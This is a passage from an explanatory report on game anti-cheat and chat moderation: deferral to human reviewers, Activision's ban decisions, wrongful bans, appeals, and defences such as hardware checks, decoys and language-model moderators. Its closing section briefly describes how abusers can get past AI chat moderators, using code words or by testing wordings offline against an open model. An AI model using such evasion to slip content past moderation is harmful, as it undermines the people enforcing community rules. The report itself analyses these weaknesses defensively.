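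In the first table's example, a similar change could double the number of honest players banned, from 99 to 198 a day, if tired reviewers upheld 4% of wrong flags instead of 2%.

Mou and colleagues propose a way to allow for this. In "learning to defer", a model decides whether to classify a case itself or hand it to a person. The ideal rule is to hand over case x at time t if:

P(reviewer is right about x at time t) ≥ P(model's best guess about x is right)

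Earlier methods for deciding when a model should hand a message to a human reviewer mostly assume that the reviewer's accuracy is constant over time. Suppose the model is 85% sure about a message, and a reviewer is right about such messages 90% of the time in the morning and 80% in the late afternoon. The model should hand over the message in the morning and classify it itself in the late afternoon. A newer method learns how reviewers' accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers.

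One test used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The best version of the method raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1% when the reviewer steadily got worse, from 91.1% to 92.5% when the reviewer warmed up and then tired, and from 93.0% to 93.9% when the reviewer improved with practice.

All three reviewers in this test were simulated. Their chance of answering correctly depended only on a tweet's position in a sequence of ten, not on its difficulty. Mou and colleagues designed each reviewer's accuracy curve to cross the model's accuracy at least once, which is when timing matters. They replayed real people's answers only for image labelling, where the method gained 3.8 and 1.8 points for two annotators and 0.8 points for a third, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. They say that nobody has validated the method with real moderators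 and that this must happen before any high-stakes use.

The method also assumes that the correct label for a given input doesn't change over time. In a game, both the reviewer and the detector can become less accurate. If the method relies on the model's outdated confidence scores, it will assign cases to the model that a tired reviewer who knows the new slang would still judge better. Mou and colleagues warn that their approach could reduce human oversight when the model is wrong, and that a studio could misuse records of each reviewer's accuracy to monitor its workers.

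### What review does to reviewers

In the Call of Duty data, moderators took 5,655 actions for offensive chat, 5,881 for offensive names or clan tags and 2,377 for cheating against players reported between March 1 and 7, 2023. More than four-fifths of these actions therefore required someone to read abusive text, and moderators also reviewed many reports that led to no action.

Kocielnik and colleagues note that research on toxic content often overlooks moderators. They cite evidence that repeated exposure can lower moderators' empathy and leave them needing breaks and even a period of recovery. It can also make them less sensitive to abuse, which leads to more mistakes and disagreement in their labels. A moderator who has become used to insults will clear messages that a new colleague would punish, and a detector trained on those decisions will learn the looser standard.

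The researchers suggest that reviewers work in teams, supervise one another, take breaks and use methods for recovering emotionally between cases, all of which reduce the number of cases each person can review. Automation can handle the most obvious abuse, but the remaining cases are then harder on average, so a studio shouldn't expect its reviewers to keep the same speed.

### How Activision decides on bans

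In November 2023, Activision wrote that "Machine Learning systems do not issue bans" in Call of Duty. Its models looked for new cheating behaviour and gathered suspicious accounts, and its staff checked the results. One model scanned replays for signs of cheats such as wallhacks and flagged clips for the team. A PC running this model could process up to 1,000 clips a day, not many more than the 700 a person could, but the company could add more PCs.

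Player reports could not lead to a ban by themselves, because the account also had to have triggered other detections. Activision counted only the first report that one player filed about another, so repeated reports from one angry opponent had no extra effect, though five friends could still file one each.

The company puts some suspected cheaters into restricted matchmaking until it has reviewed their accounts, and by spring 2025 it was trying to shorten their wait. Windows Central's *TeamRICOCHET unveils plan to use machine learning* reports that fewer than 0.15% of players in Black Ops 6 and Warzone were in restricted matchmaking at any time. In a game with a million players, 0.15% would be 1,500 people, and the figure doesn't show how many of them were innocent.

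According to GamerHeadlines, Activision's David Andrews told IGN in September 2026 that the vast majority of bans come from automated systems that have been reviewed. He said reviewers can use a player's input records, long-term changes in statistics such as win-loss ratio, and a tool that reconstructs the whole match.

This does not show that Activision has reversed its 2023 policy. Automation doesn't have to involve machine learning, since a fixed rule can trigger a ban when a scanner finds a known cheat program on a player's computer. The 2023 report itself says that the game often removed cheaters from a match immediately. Both statements could be true of the same process if fixed rules issue most bans and people check what the models find. Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy* includes behavioural models among its detection methods, but a model can be used to find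 suspects without being allowed to ban them.

It is also unclear what "reviewed" means. Activision's staff could approve each automated ban, or they could test a detection system before launch and then let it ban players without further checks. The second process is faster, but any error the test misses affects every player who triggers it. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* that an update on November 18, 2026 wrongly banned about 1,000 Apex Legends players, and that the developer, Respawn, disabled the detection responsible and reversed all the bans.

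Combining several detections can also lead to bans of honest players. During a Call of Duty beta test in 2026, Activision banned FormaL, a player for the esports team OpTic. The team said the reason was "playing too well". Activision quickly reversed the ban and blamed "a unique overlap between separate detections", according to Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*. If two detectors each flagged 0.5% of honest players and their errors were independent, only about 25 of the 990,000 honest players in the example would trigger both. But if a fifth of the players flagged by one also triggered the other, perhaps because they were exceptionally good, 990 would trigger both. Activision has not said what the detections were, so skill is only one possible explanation.

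### The wrongful bans of October 2024

Activision admitted to false bans in October 2024, two years before the admission that Parreno's article calls its first. The company said it had disabled "a workaround to a detection system" in Modern Warfare III and Warzone, according to PC Gamer's *Activision says it fixed a 'workaround' in Call of Duty anti-cheat* (2024). It said the workaround had affected a small number of legitimate accounts, all of which it had restored. It did not explain how the workaround worked or say how many accounts it had affected.

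The rest of the account comes mainly from cheat developers. They claimed that Activision's scanner treated certain text in a computer's memory as proof of a cheat, and that an attacker could get another player banned by sending them a message containing that text. They also said that people had been doing this for months. PC Gamer could not verify the method but found it consistent with Activision's description.

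A hacker called Vizor later claimed responsibility and said the victims numbered "thousands upon thousands", according to GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty hacker says "I had my fun"*. Slashdot's *Hacker Says They Banned 'Thousands' of Call of Duty Gamers* (2024) recounts that Vizor told this to TechCrunch, which met him through Zebleer, a cheat developer who said he had seen Vizor use the exploit. The supporting witness therefore also came from the cheat trade, which benefits from embarrassing Activision. Activision had reason to make the number sound low, and PC Gamer points out that "a small number" is hard to interpret for a company that regularly bans tens of thousands of players.

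If the cheat developers' account is right, the attackers reversed the usual form of strategic evasion. With almost no effort, they changed the input that the detector received about an innocent player, which caused it to flag that player. Retraining would not have prevented this, because the weak point the developers describe is a fixed rule, not a trained classifier. A reviewer who watched the victim's matches might have noticed that the play showed no sign of cheating, but one who looked only at the scanner's record would have seen the same false evidence that triggered the ban.

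### Appeals

Appeals are the last chance to correct a wrong ban, and studios can use them to find where their process fails. The Warzone streamer BobbyPoff, who believes he was a target of the 2024 exploit, received a permanent ban on October 3. He appealed and publicly defended himself for about two weeks before Activision restored his account. The hacker Vizor said that the exploit could have gone unnoticed for years if he had attacked only unknown players. His claim is a boast, but relying on complaints does have this weakness, since the studio hears most about mistakes that affect famous people.

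Most appeals probably come from guilty players, even if honest players are more likely to appeal. In the first table, a studio with good reviewers bans 5,700 cheaters and 99 honest players a day. If half of the honest players and 5% of the cheaters appeal, the studio receives about 335 appeals a day, of which 15% are justified. A reviewer who rejects six out of every seven appeals may come to expect guilt and miss the justified ones.

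Appeals work better if the second reviewer is a different person and looks at different evidence. That reviewer cannot assume that the machine made the mistake. In September 2026, Bulkhead, the developer of the shooter WARDOGS, permanently banned a streamer who had reported a cheater. The game's anti-cheat process combines AI detection with human review, and a human moderator had made the mix-up, as yasimas (2026) reports in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*. Bulkhead quickly withdrew the ban.

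Studios differ in how much they explain. Since 2025, Activision has told players when it has received and processed their reports, according to Call of Duty, but these notices go to the person who complained, not the accused. When banned Modern Warfare 4 players insisted they were innocent, the game's official community account replied with a video clip, as Z0RN (2026) reports in *Call of Duty*. A match clip can be convincing evidence of obvious cheating, and it reveals less about the detector than a technical explanation would. It is less useful against subtle cheating, where the evidence may be a statistical pattern over hundreds of shots.

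Wrong bans can also lead to lawsuits. For years, disputes over moderation and anti-cheat systems mostly stayed in support tickets and account appeals. Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave of Games* (2026) argues that this may be changing because studios rely more on automated enforcement and because a ban can now cost a player real money in games with paid creators and digital economies. Fenwick is a law firm with an interest in predicting litigation, but the cases above include a professional player and a streamer, whose income and reputation can depend on their accounts.

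Fenwick also describes a conflict between players' demands for transparent, consistent decisions and companies' need to protect their detection systems. Human review can help a studio defend a ban, because someone can explain the decision without disclosing how the detector works. It can also create evidence against the studio if records show that moderators judged the same conduct differently.

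## Could other defences replace retraining and review?

No single alternative could replace retraining and review. Other defences make cheating more expensive, less rewarding or less harmful, but cheat sellers adapt to most of them too, and some depend on the detector they would replace. In May 2026 EA, the publisher of Battlefield 6, switched on new anti-cheat checks, and the share of matches with a cheater fell from 5.61% to 3.14% in eight days, according to EA. By the start of June it had risen back to 5.09%.

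In the cost model, a player weighs the gain from escaping a flag against the cost of changing what the detector sees. The table shows where each defence acts.

| Defence | What it changes | What the studio must still keep up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Adds the cost of finding out the rule | The rule, once sellers have worked it out |
| Ban waves | Delay what sellers learn | The detector, after each wave |
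| Hardware checks | Add a cost before the match starts | The checks, once sellers can fake a pass |
| Hardware bans | Raise the gain from escaping a flag | The detector and the way of recognising a computer |
| Legal action | Raises the cost for one seller's customers | The list of sellers |
| Server culling | Lowers the gain from a wallhack | Very little, but it affects only wallhacks |
| Restricted matchmaking | Lowers the harm that suspects do | The detector that picks the suspects |
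| Decoys | Raise the cost of an aimbot that reads the screen | The decoys |
| Language models that read a written policy | Shorten the delay after a rule change | The policy, a list of slang and tests of both |

### Keeping the rule secret

A studio that hides its rule makes players guess where the threshold is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyse a firm that does this while people estimate the rule from the verdicts they see others receive. They define:

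price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

The term err(f, g) is the share of people whom the rule f misclassifies when they adapt to their guess g of the rule, and err(f, f) is the share it misclassifies when they know the rule. If err(f, g) is larger than err(f, f), the firm would misclassify fewer people by publishing the rule.

A small error in guessing the threshold can have a large effect because people who adapt stop just below where they think it is. Suppose the studio in the earlier worked example sets its strict threshold of 0.55 and relies on honest players, whose scores run up to 0.75, to lower theirs. If they know the threshold, all of them get under it. If they think it is 0.60, the detector flags 27% of honest players. These are the 7% who started between 0.55 and 0.60 and saw no need to change, and the 20% who started higher and lowered their scores only to just below 0.60.

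Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret reduces accuracy whenever it changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the rule would misclassify if published. All of these changes are from cleared to flagged. Each new flag corrects a mistake if the person is guilty and creates one if not. Secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the published rule would make, so when it changes more than twice that many verdicts, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

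Cheat detection is different because honest players usually don't adapt to it, so the extra flags fall on cheaters. At a threshold of 0.75 and a cost of 5 per unit, the detector catches 17% of cheaters who know the threshold. If they all think it is 0.80, they don't lower their scores enough and it catches 83%. If they think it is 0.70, fewer of them find it worthwhile to go that low and it catches 33%. A wrong guess in either direction helps the studio. The theorem therefore supports publishing chat rules, which honest players can follow, but not a cheat detector's threshold.

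Studios do withhold details of their cheat detection. Embark Studios, which makes The Finals and ARC Raiders, lists a kernel-level scanner and trained models among its defences in *Ensuring Fair Play* (2026), and says it has others that it does not disclose. Its executive producer, Aleksander Grøndal, said that sharing too much can make it easier for cheaters to adapt (Takahashi, 2026, *ARC Raiders makes push to stop cheating ahead of October 8 update*).

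Valve was more open in 2018, when John McDonald publicly described which data VACnet used and how Valve trained it. Retraining limits the harm from that kind of openness. A cheat seller who knows that the detector examines aim around each shot can make that aim look human, but Valve can train the next version on examples of the cheat, provided someone has labelled its users. Describing the inputs also gives away much less than revealing the threshold.

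Secrecy becomes less effective over time in any case, because cheat sellers can learn from every ban. If a detector used only one score, a seller could run 99 test accounts with scores from 0.01 to 0.99 and locate the threshold to within 0.01 from a single round of bans. Real detectors use many inputs, so the search takes longer, but sellers also learn from their customers' bans. Honest players have no such network to learn from, and in the loan data that Ghalme and colleagues studied, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections.

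### Ban waves or quick removal

Delaying bans slows this learning, but the cheaters keep playing in the meantime. Suppose a seller updates a cheat three days after the first bans, and the studio then needs ten days to label new cases and retrain. If the studio bans at once, it blocks the cheat for three days in every 13, so the cheat's users play freely 77% of the time. If it waits 30 days before banning, it blocks the cheat for three days in every 43, and the users play freely 93% of the time. In this example, waiting cuts retraining from 28 times a year to eight or nine, but cheaters spoil more matches for honest players.

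A ban wave hits many customers at once, which may damage a seller's reputation more than bans issued a few at a time. But Activision's David Andrews prefers prevention and quick removal. According to GamerHeadlines, he also wants to avoid depending on any one method that sellers can eventually bypass, and he has hired former cheat developers to help find new methods. According to PC Gamer, Activision said that fewer than 1% of cheating attempts in the Black Ops 7 beta reached a match. Activision also gave a median time to detection of three matches, which PC Gamer thought was a little high.

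Quick bans leave less time to check them. After wrongly banning the professional player FormaL in the 2026 beta, Activision said it was still working on its thresholds, according to Parreno (2026, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted*).

### Hardware checks before a match

Call of Duty and Battlefield 6 both check a PC before letting it into a match. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains two of these checks. TPM 2.0, a security feature on the processor or motherboard, verifies that nobody has tampered with the PC's startup. Secure Boot lets the PC load only trusted software when Windows starts. According to GamesBeat's *Call of Duty beefs up Ricochet anti-cheat to detect unapproved devices*, Activision added a remote check by a Microsoft cloud service for ranked play in Black Ops 7. This is harder to fool because the final judgement happens away from the cheater's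 computer.

EA publishes the most detailed figures on what happens after games introduce such checks. Its "match infection rate" is the share of matches affected by at least one cheater.

| Period | Battlefield 6 match infection rate |
|---|---|
| Launch week | about 2% |
| Month after launch | 2.3–2.5% |
| Start of May 2026 | 4.81% |
| May 11, before the new checks | 5.61% |
| May 19, a week after they began | 3.14% |
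| Start of June | 5.09% |
| Later in June | 5.52% |

Around May 19, EA saw most cheat developers switch to faking TPM compliance. By the start of June, nearly four-fifths of the improvement had disappeared. The launch figures come from Windows Central and the June figures from EA.

Part of the weakness came from an exemption. EA had relaxed the TPM standard for players whose motherboards had faulty firmware, and cheaters exploited it. Closing the gap would affect about 1.24% of active accounts. EA (2026) says it confirmed that most of these were evading its checks on purpose, while the rest belonged to legitimate players who needed a firmware update. On August 28, EA had known about the trick for about three months but still described full enforcement as a coming change, because it could not stop the cheating immediately without locking out legitimate players.

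These figures have weaknesses. EA's ranked mode began on the same day as the new checks, so the mix of players may have changed. The rate also includes suspected cheaters, whom EA says it identifies from a growing set of signals, so some of the rise since launch could reflect better counting. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raises the opposite problem, that a company can hardly count cheaters who leave no trace.

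Even a successful check lowers a detector's precision, because a smaller share of the remaining players are cheaters. Suppose hardware checks keep out 8,000 of the 10,000 cheaters in the example game. A detector with 60% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would then flag 1,200 cheaters and 4,950 honest players, and its precision would drop from 55% to about 20%. The studio would have fewer flags to review, but a larger share of them would be wrong.

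Blocking cheats also gives behavioural detectors fewer examples to learn from, because a cheat that never runs in a match leaves no record of play. After Apex Legends moved to EA's anti-cheat system in September 2026, its developer Respawn reported 265,550 prevented attempts and 12,969 banned accounts in the first week, according to GamerHeadlines' *Apex Legends Javelin Anticheat Stops 265,550 Attempts* (2026). The system can stop unauthorised software before a cheat works, so a block does not always lead to a ban.

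Some cheats don't touch the PC's software. Devices such as the Cronus Zen alter the signals from a controller to steady a player's aim, and Respawn banned 1,201 accounts in one week for using the Zen. Activision looks for these devices in the timing and consistency of a player's inputs, because they are too configurable to have one signature. It told players that this was not "a one-and-done solution". Studios therefore use behavioural detection to look for cheats that hardware checks miss.

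### Hardware bans and legal action

Embark made its penalties harsher in autumn 2026. It now permanently bans every account caught cheating, and also bans accounts that have ever been associated with a banned copy of the game, according to GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Developer Warns of “No Second Chances”*. It has also lowered its threshold for banning a player's hardware, according to GameBrief's *ARC Raiders Anti-Cheat Update and October 8 Details* (2026).

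Harsher bans give cheaters more reason to hide, because they gain more by escaping a flag. In the worked example, raising this gain from 0.25 to 1 cuts the share of cheaters caught from 67% to 17%. The average cheater loses about 0.17 from bans in both cases, but also loses 0.33 from holding back in the harsher case, compared with 0.02 in the milder one. Harsher bans can therefore reduce the damage cheaters do while lowering the detector's recall.

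Hardware bans also make a wrong ban more serious, particularly for someone linked to a cheater only through a shared or second-hand copy of the game, so they increase the need for people to review appeals. Embark says that a member of its team reviews every appeal.

Legal action targets cheat sellers instead of players. In September 2026, Activision said it had helped to close 31 of the main sellers, according to Burdette (2026) in *Activision publishes new RICOCHET anti-cheat update*. Kicevski (2026) notes in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play* that Activision did not say what period the totals it published in August covered. In August 2025 the company had already claimed nearly 40 closures since a game's launch, so it must have changed what it counts.

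Parreno reports that the seller Elocarry confirmed it would stop selling after Activision delivered its letter in person. Other sellers changed their names and kept selling, according to Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta*. According to Activision's September update, many apparently different cheats are the same product under a new logo. Closing one reseller therefore achieves little, while closing the developer behind several brands would affect all their customers.

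In August 2026, Embark's anti-cheat engineer Tom van Dijck said the studio could not keep up with cheat makers because that would take thousands of developers (Taylor-Hill, 2026, *Embark Studios Addresses Cheaters*).

### Server culling and decoys

A wallhack can show an opponent behind a wall only if the game has sent that opponent's position to the cheater's computer. Server culling withholds positions until the player needs them. Activision planned to introduce it in Modern Warfare 4, according to KitGuru's *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4 gets new anti-cheat upgrades*. Of the defences considered here, it comes closest to removing the need to keep up with new cheats, because updating a cheat cannot reveal data the computer never received. It cannot block wallhacks completely, since the server has to send a position slightly before the opponent comes into view, and it does nothing against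 aimbots.

Visual aimbots are especially hard to stop by protecting data. They capture the screen, find players with an image-recognition model and move the mouse. They can run on a second computer, so a scanner on the one running the game may find nothing.

*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AimTrap, a system that sets traps for aimbots. It adds patterns to the game's scenery that an image-recognition model mistakes for players but a person does not. An aimbot repeatedly locks on to these decoys, while honest players have no reason to aim at them. AimTrap also puts camouflage patterns on the real players to hide them from the aimbot. In tests against one open-source aimbot, the decoys worked 96.9% of the time and the camouflage 85.1%. The patterns are part of the game's ordinary textures, so they barely slow the game down.

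Decoys avoid the main weakness of behavioural detection, because skilled honest players are no more likely than poor ones to shoot at an empty wall. The reported false positive rate is about one in 54,000 in simulation and one in 29 million in real matches. Rates that low almost certainly count individual aiming movements, not players. If each of 990,000 honest players made 1,000 such movements a day, the real-match rate would produce about 35 wrong flags a day and the simulated rate about 18,000. A studio would need to know which rate applies to its own game before banning players automatically.

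A seller could respond by training the aimbot's image model to ignore the decoys. Open-source vision models have made such cheats easy to build, as Wang and colleagues note, and would also make them easy to update. The studio could then produce new patterns. This is a form of retraining, but the studio could make the patterns in advance instead of waiting for reviewers to label the new cheat's users.

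### Restricting whom suspects meet

A studio can also leave suspects in the game but match them mostly with one another, as Call of Duty's restricted matchmaking does. Activision stresses that these players have had their accounts flagged but are not confirmed cheaters. Trust-score matching extends the idea to all players by scoring each account and grouping players with similar scores.

Suppose the detector in the example game flags 6,000 cheaters and 4,950 honest players, and the studio puts all of them in a separate pool. The other 4,000 cheaters stay among the 989,050 players in the main pool. In a ten-player match, the chance that an honest player there meets at least one cheater falls from 8.6% to 3.6%, although the total number of cheaters hasn't changed. The 4,950 honest players in the separate pool meet a cheater in nearly every match.

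Containment works only as well as the detector behind it. If recall drops from 60% to 30%, the chance of meeting a cheater in the main pool rises back to 6.2%. Cheaters can also avoid containment by buying an account with a good trust score. Still, containment eases the dilemma over ban waves, because a studio can protect most players right away without telling cheaters they have been flagged. A cheater who keeps meeting other cheaters will probably guess, though.

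### Language models that read the rules

For chat, a studio could give its written code of conduct to a large language model and ask the model to judge each message against it. When the rules change, the studio edits the text and the new rule takes effect without new training labels. This deals with concept shift faster than retraining, but it does not make insults harder to disguise.

The new rule may not work well at first, since GPT-4o-mini became worse at naming the type of abuse after Ubisoft revised its categories. A studio would still need people to label a test set under the new rules, but 400 flagged lines are enough to measure precision to within about five percentage points, whereas training a detector can take tens of thousands of labelled lines.

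Language models' accuracy has varied widely between tests. Phi-4 came close to human raters on Twitch messages, but most of the Roblox conversations that gpt-oss-120b flagged were harmless. The two tests used different tasks as well as different models, and neither used the strongest models now available.

Cost depends on how much chat the model reads. Yang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o-mini works out to about $96 per million lines. If a million players each sent 20 lines a day, that would come to about $1,900 a day. For the same chat, running Phi-4 at the speed Fuchs and colleagues reached would take nearly 60 professional graphics cards working around the clock, and more at busy hours.

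A studio can cut the cost by sending the large model only the lines that a small detector classifies with low confidence, as Roblox does. But then the small detector must be kept up to date. If it clears, with high confidence, a taunt that the studio banned yesterday, the line never reaches the large model. The studio could instead use the large model to relabel old chat under the new rules and retrain the small detector on the result. This saves human labelling but still requires retraining.

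New slang remains a problem because a written policy can't list insults that players haven't coined yet. Adding a word and its definition to the prompt is much quicker than collecting training examples, but someone has to notice the word first. None of these tests separates slang coined after the model's training from older slang, so they don't show how much new slang such models miss. The nearest evidence is the algospeak experiment, in which a few code words were often enough to get a sentence past the models.

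Using a public model also lets abusers practise evading it. Anyone can download an open model, paste in the game's published rules and try out wordings until one passes, without sending a message that the studio could punish. A studio can make this practice less reliable by keeping its full prompt private or by training the model further on its own players' chat, but the second option still requires retraining.
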